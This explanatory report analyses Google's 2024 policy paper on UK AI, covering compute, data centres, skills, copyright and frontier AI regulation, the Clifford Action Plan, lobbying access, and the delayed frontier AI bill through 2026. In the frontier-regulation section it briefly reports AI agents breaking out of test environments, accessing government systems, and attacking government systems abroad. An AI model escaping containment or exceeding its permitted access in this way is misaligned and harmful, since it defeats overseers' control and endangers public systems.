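# Google's 2024 Policy Paper "Unlocking the UK's AI Potential"

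## The paper of September 2024 and the government it addressed

*Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* is a policy paper that Google UK published on 19 September 2024, eleven weeks after a general election brought Labour to power. Debbie Weinstein, then Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland, signed the foreword. Google wanted the new government to impose few rules on the most advanced AI models and to let developers train models on copyrighted works without asking permission. It also wanted investment in computing power, data centres and skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for these areas until July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished it in his first days as prime minister and spread its AI work across government, as Ball (2026) described in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

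*Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and developers without their own chips can rent time on them over the internet ("the cloud"). *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Text and data mining* (TDM) is the copying of works in bulk for software to analyse, including for training AI models. Copyright law reserves copying to the rights holder, so AI companies want a *TDM exception*, a rule that allows this copying without permission. In 2024 British law had such an exception only for non-commercial research.

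Google had a financial interest in most of these questions. It owns Google DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, which develops its leading models. *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a study Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First, put the company's British workforce at 6,500. In January 2024 Google announced a $1 billion data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire, so British electricity prices and the queue for grid connections would soon affect it directly. It also sells cloud computing to the state. The Department for Transport is a customer, and Google helped the Office for National Statistics run the 2021 census online. Computer Weekly put Google Cloud's sales through G-Cloud, the government's framework for buying cloud services, at £2.8 million in the first quarter of 2023. That is a small sum for Google, but the company plainly wanted more public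 sector business, since it announced a dedicated division for it the same year.

### What was undecided that summer

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it listed no bill to do so.

On 26 July the science secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned an AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford, a tech entrepreneur who chaired the state research funder ARIA. According to the UK government's press release *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, Clifford was to deliver his recommendations in September, after talking to "key figures across industry and civil society". Google published its paper that same month and welcomed the plan by name in the introduction.

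*UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (Alliance News, 2 August 2024) reported that Labour had shelved £1.3 billion of computing funding promised by the Conservatives. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research. DSIT told BBC News that the previous government had promised the money without ever putting it in the department's budget (*Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*). Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. An earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource survived, according to The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*. When Google urged the government in September to stay committed to compute, ministers had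 just cut the Edinburgh supercomputer and had announced nothing to replace it.

The government treated data centres more favourably, designating them as critical national infrastructure on 12 September, a week before Google's paper. It announced this in a written statement to Parliament, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024). Energy and water systems already had that status. The status lets ministers support the sector in a critical incident such as a cyber attack or an outage, as the government explained in its press release *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. It does not by itself shorten the wait for a grid connection or lower electricity bills, which were Google's complaints.

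### Eight recommendations in front, fourteen inside

Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024) has three themes: infrastructure and innovation, the workforce, and the adoption of AI by government and business. It lists eight headline recommendations near the front. The body contains fourteen recommendations that are more specific, each labelled "Policy recommendation", and half of them fall under infrastructure and innovation.

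The two lists do not fully match. In the headline list, Google promises businesses "improved access to capital", but it never returns to the subject. On page 20, Google recommends that the UK "enable TDM for both commercial and research purposes", which would be a large change in copyright law, but the corresponding item in the headline list is only a "pro-innovation regulatory framework", with no mention of copyright. Weinstein (2024) also left copyright out of her launch post, *How AI can bring new opportunity in the UK*, where she highlighted proposals for a National Research Cloud to give researchers compute and public data, and a National Skills Service to accredit training.

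It is not known whether Google meant to keep the copyright request quiet, but it would have had a reason to, because authors, musicians and publishers were already angry about AI training. Press coverage of the paper varied. Silicon Republic's *Google says UK could be 'left behind' in the global AI race* presented it as a push against EU-style regulation, while Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, stayed close to Google's own emphasis on the research cloud, data centres and skills.

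### Where the text came from

Google took much of the paper from *The AI Opportunity Agenda*, a programme for governments in general that it had published in late 2023. It reused the three themes, their order and many of the sentences. In both texts AI is "too important not to regulate", and the right copyright framework is "one strong predictor of whether a country will be a leader". Both propose a "digital jumpstart" for small businesses, which includes digital coaches. One of the fourteen British recommendations, "governments can work with industry to leverage cloud computing", is copied from the general agenda and keeps the plural "governments", although the paper addressed only Britain's.

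In Google's general agenda, the sentence on copyright includes a call for exceptions that let developers train models on publicly available data. The UK paper drops that clause and instead cites Patrick Vallance, who recommended in 2023, as the previous government's chief scientific adviser, that the UK expressly enable text and data mining. By September 2024 he was Labour's science minister, so Google could cite a recommendation from a member of the government it was addressing. The paper also omits other parts of the agenda, including easier immigration for AI experts and an assistance programme for workers affected by AI.

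Google had already proposed the research cloud in a white paper, which Helen Kelisky, who ran Google Cloud in the UK and Ireland, launched on 4 August 2023. In her post, *A policy agenda for building a UK Research Cloud*, Kelisky (2023) dated the idea to 2020. Google Cloud's white paper, which has the same title, supplied most of the 2024 recommendation, including the words "cutting edge AI tools and high-end computational resources". The diagram in the 2024 paper still has the old name, "UK Research Cloud". In 2023 Google had specified that the service should run on "public cloud", which despite the name means computing that companies such as Google own and rent out. In 2024 it dropped that phrase from the recommendation, wrote only of "a secure cloud environment" and cited the white paper in a note.

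| Request in 2024 | Earlier Google text | What Google added for Labour's Britain |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Cloud | Google Cloud, August 2023; also in Public First, July 2023 | A role in delivering the National Data Library, Labour's plan for sharing public-sector data |
| National Skills Service | Public First, July 2023 | A place within Skills England, the new skills body, and money from the Growth and Skills levy |
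| TDM exception | General copyright passage in *The AI Opportunity Agenda* | The explicit request to cover commercial use, with Vallance in support |
| AI assessments for public services | *The AI Opportunity Agenda* | A link to Labour's own commitments on AI in public services |
| Restraint on frontier AI rules | Only a general call for risk-based regulation | A separate recommendation on binding rules for frontier laboratories |
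| Cheaper power and faster grid access for data centres | No counterpart in these texts | The whole request, including energy relief for cloud computing |

The last two rows show Google's new proposals. Both respond to decisions the new government was working on, one about the promised legislation on powerful models and the other about the planning reform for data centres that Google welcomed in the same chapter. Elsewhere, Google mostly attached old proposals to new institutions.

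### The £400 billion

Weinstein emphasised one figure in both the foreword and the launch post, an estimate that AI could create over £400 billion in economic value for the UK by 2030. It comes from the Public First study, which Google released on 5 July 2023, as LBC reported in *AI tech shift is 'most profound' seen in our lifetimes* (2023).

Public First started from O*NET, an American database that divides about 800 occupations into some 17,000 tasks. It had a large language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time needed for each task by at least half. It weighted the tasks by importance, frequency and relevance to each job, and calculated the share of each occupation that AI could automate. It added up the results using American employment and wages, and matched the American occupations to British ones. Based on earlier general-purpose technologies, it assumed that the full effect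 would take 10 to 20 years.

That last assumption fits poorly with the headline. Counting from 2023, the full effect would arrive between 2033 and 2043, so the £400 billion must be the portion that arrives earlier. Public First's published method gives no adoption curve that readers could use to check that portion. The estimate also leaves out the impact on some jobs and businesses, as HRreview noted in *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*.

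Public First equated the sum with annual growth of 2.6%. When the government commissioned Clifford, it used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of productivity gains of up to 1.5% a year, and warned that they might come gradually. Google's central figure is well above the IMF's upper estimate, though growth and productivity are not quite the same measure.

The economic gain from AI depends heavily on how many firms use it. Google later conceded this, with new research suggesting that Britain would get only half of the £400 billion unless it closed its adoption gap, as Morningstar reported in *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* describes a newer model that includes adoption explicitly. It calculates the gain for each sector as µ × β × ΔA, where µ is the productivity gain per worker, β is the share of tasks exposed to AI,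 and ΔA is the change in the share of firms using it. If no more firms adopt AI, ΔA and the calculated gain are both zero, however capable the AI is.

Public First's £400 billion figure is an estimate of what AI might be worth to Britain, and it can't be used to work out the value of any single recommendation Google makes. Nothing in the published steps of the calculation varies with policy, so there are no separate totals with and without a TDM exception or a research cloud.

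### Telling influence from agreement

The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure a week before Google's paper came out. ITPro nevertheless wrote in *UK warned about data center need, again* that the government had "appeared to heed" Google's call for more data centres by making the designation. Checking the order of events can quickly rule out this kind of claim that a company got its way, but the check should use the date Google first made a request. Google had requested the research cloud and the skills service by mid-2023.

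If an official document shares an unusual phrase or design with Google's paper, borrowing is more likely than coincidence, but either side could have borrowed from the other. Google used Labour's own terms throughout the paper, including the "five missions" and the National Data Library, so finding them in later government documents would not show that the government took them from Google.

Google also had access to the people making the decisions. Kelisky wrote that Google had been testing the research cloud idea with government departments and public bodies since 2020. Google cites the government's 2023 review of compute as independent support, but its endnote lists the review's lead author, Zoubin Ghahramani, under "Cambridge University & Google". Such contacts show that Google had the opportunity to persuade the government, but they are not evidence that it succeeded.

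Google was one of several organisations asking for more computing capacity. Within days of the £1.3 billion cut, and well before Google's paper, the trade body techUK called for new compute proposals "quickly". Data centre companies, which stood to gain, also wanted more data centres, and the British head of one of them, Digital Realty, argued for this in City AM's *Build more data centres or lose AI race, London warned*.

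Requests that only Google made are therefore a better test of its influence. If the government adopts a policy that the whole industry wanted, it would quite likely have done so even if Google had published nothing, so the adoption is very little evidence of Google's influence. If ministers had set up a National Skills Service on Google's plan, with a diagnostic test for each worker and short courses that add up to the equivalent of an A-level or a degree, that would have been real evidence, because they would have been unlikely to do so without Google's influence.

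The research cloud was only partly Google's idea. Google Cloud opened its 2023 white paper by noting that the government and its research funding body, UKRI, had already announced a pilot of a national "data research cloud". Google added only the details, which were running the service on public cloud and later using it to deliver the National Data Library.

Google's influence is even harder to trace where it asked for restraint. On frontier AI, it mostly asked the government not to do too much, and a bill can fail to appear for many reasons, from a crowded parliamentary timetable to pressure from Washington. An unwritten law has no distinctive design to compare with Google's requests, so any case for Google's influence there has to rely much more on records of who met whom, and when.

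## Compute, data centres and skills: the requests and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Google had worked out the National Research Cloud in more detail than any of its other requests, although the 2024 paper gives it only a paragraph and a diagram. The detail is in the 2023 white paper, where Google Cloud proposed that a consortium of universities, technology companies and government run the service. Government would supply large public datasets, and companies would add some of their own. The cloud would hold a single copy of each large dataset, so that universities would not all pay to store the same files. Accredited researchers would log in to analyse the data there, with AI tools and rented processing power. Public data would be open to every user, sensitive data would come with conditions, and owners of commercial data could charge a fee to cover their costs.

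The white paper also promised access to charities, businesses and start-ups, but in the 2024 version Google named only researchers, academics and government data scientists as users. The cloud was now supposed to deliver the National Data Library, so Google was proposing a design for something the government had barely described. In January 2025 ministers were still promising to publish details of the library.

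Google pointed to the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a model, a pilot in which 10 federal agencies and 25 outside partners give researchers access to computing and data. Google had sat on the task force that advised Congress on NAIRR, so NAIRR is less independent support for Google's request than it looked. The same is true of the compute review, which was led by Google's Zoubin Ghahramani.

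If the state rents a research service from public cloud companies, Google may be one of the companies it pays. In the white paper's plan, industry partners "like Google" would also open their language models to researchers, and the cloud would draw on Google's collections of public data, which then held more than 200 datasets besides its satellite imagery. Researchers who learn on one company's tools tend to keep using them. Data on that scale is also slow and expensive to move, so the company that hosts the single copy keeps its customer for a long time.

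### Power for data centres

Google wrote that Britain's electricity costs were "the third highest in the EU" (Britain left the EU in 2020) and partly blamed the levies in energy bills. It asked the government to review those levies and to work with the energy department on faster grid connections.

Google also wanted the Energy Intensive Industries Scheme to cover cloud computing. It said the scheme partly protects manufacturers from the competitive damage of high electricity prices but does nothing for service industries that use just as much electricity. The argument has some merit, because a company can often serve British customers from a data centre in another country, much as a manufacturer can ship goods from abroad. But if data centres stop paying levies, either other customers and taxpayers make up the difference or the government spends less, and Google did not say which it preferred.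 Google had a data centre on the way in Hertfordshire, so it would have been among the first to benefit. It supported its claim that data centres create thousands of jobs with a 2019 study of its own data centres in Europe.

### Skills, procurement and trade

The National Skills Service would have four parts. An online diagnostic would test a worker's skills, recommend training and show which skills each sector lacked. A platform would list courses from employers, colleges, trade unions and training companies. A standard accreditation system would help employers judge what each course was worth. Workers could combine short courses into a qualification equivalent to a T-level (a technical qualification taken at about 18), an A-level or a degree.

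Google already runs such courses. It gave its own Digital Garage as the example of free training on the platform, and suggested that the Growth and Skills levy, which employers pay, could fund some of the paid courses. Under the proposed system, a certificate such as the one for Google's AI Essentials course, which takes under ten hours, could count towards something that takes a school leaver two years.

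Google wanted assessments of where AI could help in health, education and transport, and wanted public sector procurement teams to have "an AI-first approach". It suggested that government start with AI search, customer service and document summaries. Google sells products for all three, and the paper described a holiday company's use of Google's customer service tool.

On trade, Google asked for an AI Opportunity Alliance, with the United States as a possible first partner. It quoted with approval a State Department strategy of May 2024 against "digital sovereignty and protectionism". Google would lose business if Britain adopted a policy of buying from British cloud companies, so it had reason to want ministers to take the American side.

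### What Clifford recommended

DSIT published Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. In its response the same day, DSIT marked 47 "Agree" and two "Partially agree". For the remaining one, on copyright, it said only that it had launched a consultation. Ministers later said they had accepted all 50.

| Google's request | Closest recommendation in the Action Plan | DSIT's reply in January 2025 |
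|---|---|---|
| A national compute strategy | 1: a long-term plan within six months and a 10-year investment commitment | Agree; strategy due in spring 2025 |
| More compute for researchers, partly through the cloud | 2 and 3: at least 20 times the capacity of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) by 2030, with directors who allocate it to priority projects | Agree; a new supercomputer to at least double capacity |
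| Faster grid access | 4: AI Growth Zones, areas with quicker planning decisions and power supply | Agree; first zone at Culham in Oxfordshire |
| Levy review and energy relief for cloud computing | 4: consider making data centres eligible for "relevant relief schemes" | No answer on relief |
| A research cloud that delivers the National Data Library | 7 to 12: at least five high-impact public datasets, publishing guidelines, new data collection, data offered together with compute | Agree; details due by summer 2025 |
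| National Skills Service | 19: prepare lifelong learning for AI and consider foreign models | Agree; due in autumn 2025 |
| AI-minded procurement teams | 38 to 43: staged funding, national tenders, shared and open code | Agree; most updates due in autumn 2025 |
| AI Opportunity Alliance with the US | 6: compute partnerships with like-minded countries | Agree; part of the compute strategy |

Google's paper and Clifford's plan covered nearly the same subjects, and anyone listing what a country needed for AI in 2024 would have included most of them. "Agree" also committed the government to little. DSIT replied to each of the six data recommendations that it would "explore" how to take the recommendation forward.

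The biggest difference is over who controls the computers. Clifford divided compute into sovereign (owned or allocated by the public sector), domestic (private, but on British soil) and international. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest part but still wanted much more of it, so that the government could direct it to national priorities and keep critical services running if the market failed. Since "allocated" could include rented capacity, his definition doesn't rule out a commercial cloud. But he also wanted the public system to use a range of hardware suppliers to avoid *vendor lock-in*, where a customer can no longer afford to leave a supplier. A research cloud on one company's servers would carry the same risk, and Google's recommendation included no safeguard against it.

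The twentyfold target is modest, because Clifford assumed that compute requirements would keep growing fourfold every year. At that rate they grow twentyfold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. He described the expansion as a need to "run to stand still", but on his own assumption publicly funded researchers would fall far behind. The expansion would also be fairly cheap, because he expected a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing as it did when he wrote. At 2030 prices, 20 times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much as the original capacity did.

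On data, Clifford's recommendation to offer researchers compute and datasets together came closest to the research cloud. He was more protective of the data than Google, which had called open data "the bedrock of sustainable AI R&D". He called government datasets a public asset that needed careful valuation, and he wanted a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to offer AI companies access to the best of them in return for a share of the economic gains and some influence. A sovereign AI unit is also hard to reconcile with Google's warning about digital sovereignty, although Clifford counted Google DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners".

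Clifford cited Singapore's national online platform for AI skills, but suggested only that Skills England consider the merits of such approaches. His plan omits the diagnostic test, the accreditation system and the progression from short courses to degrees that made Google's proposal distinctive.

The Action Plan's procurement recommendations would help Google's smaller competitors. Start-ups would get paid for each round of a tender they completed, and national tenders would encourage new entrants and avoid "commercial frameworks" where possible. Google sells cloud services to government through G-Cloud, which is broadly that kind of framework. Contractors would have to keep reviewing and adopting newer technology. Google had asked for buyers who were keener on AI, but these recommendations could also make it easier for buyers to change supplier.

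Energy relief is the closest match, but Clifford's wording is vague. He didn't mention the Energy Intensive Industries Scheme, or even electricity. Every UK data centre company stood to gain from a relief scheme, so this match can't show that Google in particular persuaded him.

### The footnotes

Clifford never cited Google's September paper, though he used its headline number, writing that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In a footnote he cited the Public First study, whose title names Google, but he did not mention in the main text that Google had commissioned the estimate.

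Seven of the eight access dates in the footnotes, including the one for this study, are 15 October 2024. The shared date looks more like somebody checking the references in one sitting than a sign that Clifford's team found the study through Google's paper. The team had time to find it that way, because Google's paper had come out almost four weeks earlier, but the study had been public since July 2023.

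The figures for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also suggest that Clifford was not working from Google's paper. Google wrote that AlphaFold had saved a billion years of research time. Clifford put it at 400 million years, and it would be odd for him to cut the paper's most flattering statistic by more than half if he were drawing on it.

He cited "business leader interviews" from August 2024 for two estimates of the time AI saves at work. He did not name the people he interviewed. They could have included someone from Google, but the interviews came before its paper.

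Clifford cited two other organisations for actual policy: the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, on hiring technical specialists into the civil service, and the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, on the cost and complexity of visas. The Coalition receives funding from Google, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation based partly on freedom-of-information requests. It is also close to Clifford, who co-founded and co-owns the investment firm Entrepreneur First. The firm's chief operating officer sat on the Coalition's board. Google's ideas could have reached Clifford indirectly through the Coalition, but he cited it on visas, and Google's paper had made no request about them.

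### Who met whom

Clifford worked for the government as an outside adviser, and no list of the people he met for the plan seems to be public. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a written answer from Feryal Clark, a junior DSIT minister, who was asked whether her department had edited the plan before publication. She replied that it was an independent report, that Clifford had "engaged widely", and that he had regularly updated ministers, but she did not directly say whether the department had edited it. Another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament mentions roundtables with civil society, academics, investors and industry. Which?'s *The AI Opportunities Action Plan* notes that the consumer group took part in consultations in August 2024.

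DSIT recorded that the science secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed "AI Opportunities" with DeepMind on 24 July 2024, two days before he commissioned the plan. In August he discussed the plan with the AI company Anthropic, and then with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Clark met Google's UK policy lead on 4 September, and Kyle met Tony Blair a week later. Kyle's first recorded meeting with Google about the plan was on 7 January 2025, six days before publication. DSIT (2025) disclosed that he met Debbie Weinstein that day, in a series of talks that also included Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the data centre company Nscale. This looks like a briefing for companies whose support the government wanted at the launch, and it was late to change the recommendations.

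On data centres, the record shows Google reacting to the government. DSIT (2025) noted that Google had "reached out off the back of" the decision to make data centres critical national infrastructure, and a senior official spoke to the company on 24 October 2024. Kyle met Google the same day, together with Meta, Apple, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator, to discuss investment and regulation (DSIT, 2025).

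Google had good access to government. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reported that senior officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more often than they met any other company, and that one flew out for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue" at a cost of over £6,000. The Citizens' *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025) cites a count by Democracy for Sale of 161 meetings between ministers and Big Tech in Labour's first six months, 90 of them with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

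Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, told Democracy for Sale that many in civil society were frustrated by their lack of access to technology policymaking. An unnamed industry source objected that the government had let Clifford write the policy despite his many AI investments, and had then accepted everything he proposed. Clifford's Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had replied when the article came out. Kyle answered the general complaint that July, saying "I simply will not apologize for meeting the technology companies", according to ITPro's *The UK government is teaming up with Google Cloud*.

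Meeting technology companies is part of a technology secretary's job, and the returns give only a line on what each meeting was about. When somebody requested the briefings for several meetings in summer 2024, including a roundtable that Google attended, DSIT released some of the material and withheld the rest. It argued in its *Response* (2025) that officials and companies needed a "safe space" to develop policy. That is a normal ground for refusal, but as a result the public record shows who attended the meetings and very little of what they asked for.

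### What the government delivered

In June 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the AIRR, including the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers, would raise Britain's AI computing capacity thirtyfold, as Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* records. This increase was separate from Clifford's twentyfold target, which was for growth beyond those two machines. DSIT had already said in January that researchers would soon be using both. DSIT published the compute strategy due that spring on 17 July, as the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). Scientific computing outside AI had lost the planned Edinburgh supercomputer, and DSIT's response had offered only to keep the university's existing machine running until November 2026.

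By June the government had also opened applications for AI Growth Zones. The zone at Culham was to begin with 100 megawatts of data centre capacity and grow to 500, but it depended on finding a private partner. DSIT had promised an AI Energy Council, where ministers would discuss power supply with energy and AI companies, and it had met once by June. The council can advise on grid connections and prices, but doesn't itself provide the relief Google had asked for. These reports date from mid-2025, so they don't show how much capacity, grid reform or electricity relief the government had delivered by December 2026. The National Data Library had appeared on the government's open-data site, where a page of DSIT records from July to September 2025 carries a banner asking visitors to help improve it.

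In March 2025 UKTN reported that Google planned to open a large new London office within months and to increase its British workforce to more than 7,400. Kyle met the company on 20 January and 31 March to discuss its interest in investing in AI and in the "digital transformation of government".

In his keynote at Google Cloud's London summit on 9 July, which the government published as *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (2025), he promised a closer partnership with Google Cloud and DeepMind. Computer Weekly reported that Google Cloud would help to train 100,000 civil servants by 2030. The government and Google had already produced Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini model that turns councils' handwritten planning documents and maps into digital data. In September 2024 Google had recommended that the government explore "private-sector training and tools for key units",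 and ten months later the government was getting both from Google. That agreement more likely came from the meetings of January and March than from the Action Plan, where Clifford had recommended tenders that would encourage new entrants.

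## Rules for frontier AI: the request and the promised legislation

Before it won the election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto, as quoted by Computer Weekly. The King's Speech was more cautious, promising that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the requirements would be, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

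Peter Kyle had been more specific in opposition. He wanted companies to report plans to train models above a certain level of capability, to test them under independent oversight and to keep them secure. In February 2024 he also proposed a statutory code that would oblige companies to share their test data. Big technology companies had already made voluntary safety commitments, and Labour meant to put these on a statutory footing, according to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*

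The bill was also supposed to change the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Conservative government had set up in 2023 to test frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports that DSIT wanted to make the voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that the state funds but ministers don't run from day to day. Arm's-length status would have made AISI more independent, but would not by itself have given it the right to inspect a model or stop its release.

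### What Google asked for

Apart from copyright, Google made two recommendations on regulation. The first was to "continue to invest in sector-led AI regulation". Britain has no general AI regulator, so the medicines regulator, for example, deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Google called this "a very helpful global blueprint" and noted that a forum of digital regulators had acknowledged that its members already had powers over generative AI.

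Ministers could grant this request without doing anything new. The Conservatives had taken the same approach, and the MPs on the science committee agreed with it, saying in May 2024 that it was "right to work through existing regulators". Google left out the committee's concern, in the same statement on Wired-Gov, that regulators had too little money to deal with the big developers, and its wish for the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator lacked the necessary powers.

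The second recommendation, on Labour's promised law, was that any new binding rules for frontier labs "should be considered carefully so that they don't risk losing investment and talent". Google wanted government to intervene "at points of actual harm" and to avoid "blanket research inhibitions". Under this approach, for example, if a bank's AI system unfairly rejected loan applicants, the financial regulator would act against the bank, and the lab that trained the underlying model could continue its research.

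Google also saw a chance for Britain to "differentiate itself from the EU". The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI as well as the models themselves, and puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it identifies partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Labour had never proposed anything like that. Its plan was aimed at a handful of companies, and Bird & Bird described the EU law as far broader, so Britain would have differed from the EU even with Labour's bill.

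Google's last point was that rules should follow international standards where possible, which would spare developers from different tests in every country. The same sentence calls for "truly national approaches", which is an odd request because the government was planning a national law. The phrase would make more sense in the United States, where AI companies want one federal law to replace many state laws.

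Google did not oppose all legislation, but asked for it to be "proportionate". It proposed no specific duty and no threshold for deciding which models count as frontier AI, and its chapter on regulation doesn't mention AISI. A minister could have passed quite a strict law and still called it proportionate. Google had more to lose than its American rivals because a British regulator could easily reach DeepMind in London.

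### Acting at the point of harm

There is a good case for Google's approach. The danger from a general-purpose model depends a lot on how people use it, and a medicines regulator knows more about misdiagnosis than a new AI regulator would. Lasting rules are also hard to write for a technology that changes every few months. Britain is in a weak position to impose such rules because it depends on foreign models. Smith (2026) makes this argument in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calling fast access to frontier models crucial for both cybersecurity and AI development.

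Some harms happen before a sector regulator has anything to regulate. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included both problems among the ten gaps they identified in British law. The committee noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

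Voluntary testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. Developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models to AISI. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get some of them for testing before release. The science committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused. The 2026 committee still found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

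"Blanket research inhibitions" is also an unfair description of what Kyle had proposed. Google had some reason to worry, because a duty to report a large training run affects research, but none of Kyle's requirements would have banned a line of work. Taken literally, Google's rule about points of actual harm would exclude even a duty to test a model before release, since the model may not have harmed anyone yet.

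### Do frontier rules drive investment away?

Google offered no evidence that binding rules would drive investment and talent away from Britain. In March 2025, while the bill was still official policy, Google was planning a large new London office and a bigger British workforce, which suggests that the promise of a law was not much of a deterrent. But this is only one company, and it may have guessed that the bill would be mild or would never appear.

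California passed a frontier AI law in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there. This is only weak evidence of what would happen in Britain, because California has the world's largest cluster of AI companies and can impose rules they dislike with less risk of losing them.

Smith cites better figures on model releases. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction", but Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% must come from other laws or from companies' commercial decisions. The EU's extra four percentage points are a better clue to the effect of stricter rules, although the EU has many digital laws besides the AI Act.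 These figures also measure how quickly customers get new models, which could slow even if no laboratory moved abroad.

### The Action Plan and the January promise

Matt Clifford's Action Plan of January 2025 took a position close to Google's on sector regulators. He recommended that regulators receive money to build their AI expertise (recommendation 25) and guidance from departments to enable safe innovation (26). He also wanted them to speed up AI in priority sectors, partly through *sandboxes*, in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules (27). Every regulator would publish a yearly account of how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI (28).

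Clifford was more impatient with the regulators than Google was. If these measures did too little, he wanted the government to consider a central body that could license pilot products despite sector rules. This body would have been able to overrule the regulators, whose "domain-specific expertise" Google had praised.

On frontier models, Clifford mainly asked the government to keep supporting AISI and expand its research (23). He proposed no new duties for developers and didn't tell ministers to drop their bill. In its response, DSIT promised to consult on legislation to deal with the risks from the next generation of the most powerful models. It said the law would also give companies certainty. Four months after Google's paper, the government was still publicly committed to legislating.

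### What became of the bill

The plan changed within weeks. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of that month's AI summit in Paris. In June The Guardian reported that the bill had been delayed again because Kyle now wanted a broader one, also covering copyright, which he intended for the next session of Parliament. Labour's first session ran into 2026, so there was no King's Speech in 2025 to announce it.

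The government also renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's constant focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. The statement, available on Parallel Parliament, also said the team's work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained no new legal powers with the change.

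By April 2026 ministers were using language close to Google's. Asked about compulsory safety assessments, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). AISI's role was to gather evidence of the risks. In a House of Lords debate that June, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament).

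Andy Burnham gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet as AI minister. Pressure for a law grew that autumn after reports of AI agents attacking government systems abroad. Narayan's answers varied. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Days later, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

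In that speech he compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created the factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He meant that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also weakens his case, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI, which has more than 100 specialists, has to negotiate for access. In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to unreleased models. He confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

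The nearest thing to a frontier law came through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and drinking water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, leaving the details to later regulations. Smith read the amendment much more broadly, as extending the law to AI laboratories. On her reading, if an energy company used a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it for refusing. Google is unlikely to have had this in mind when it praised sector-led regulation.

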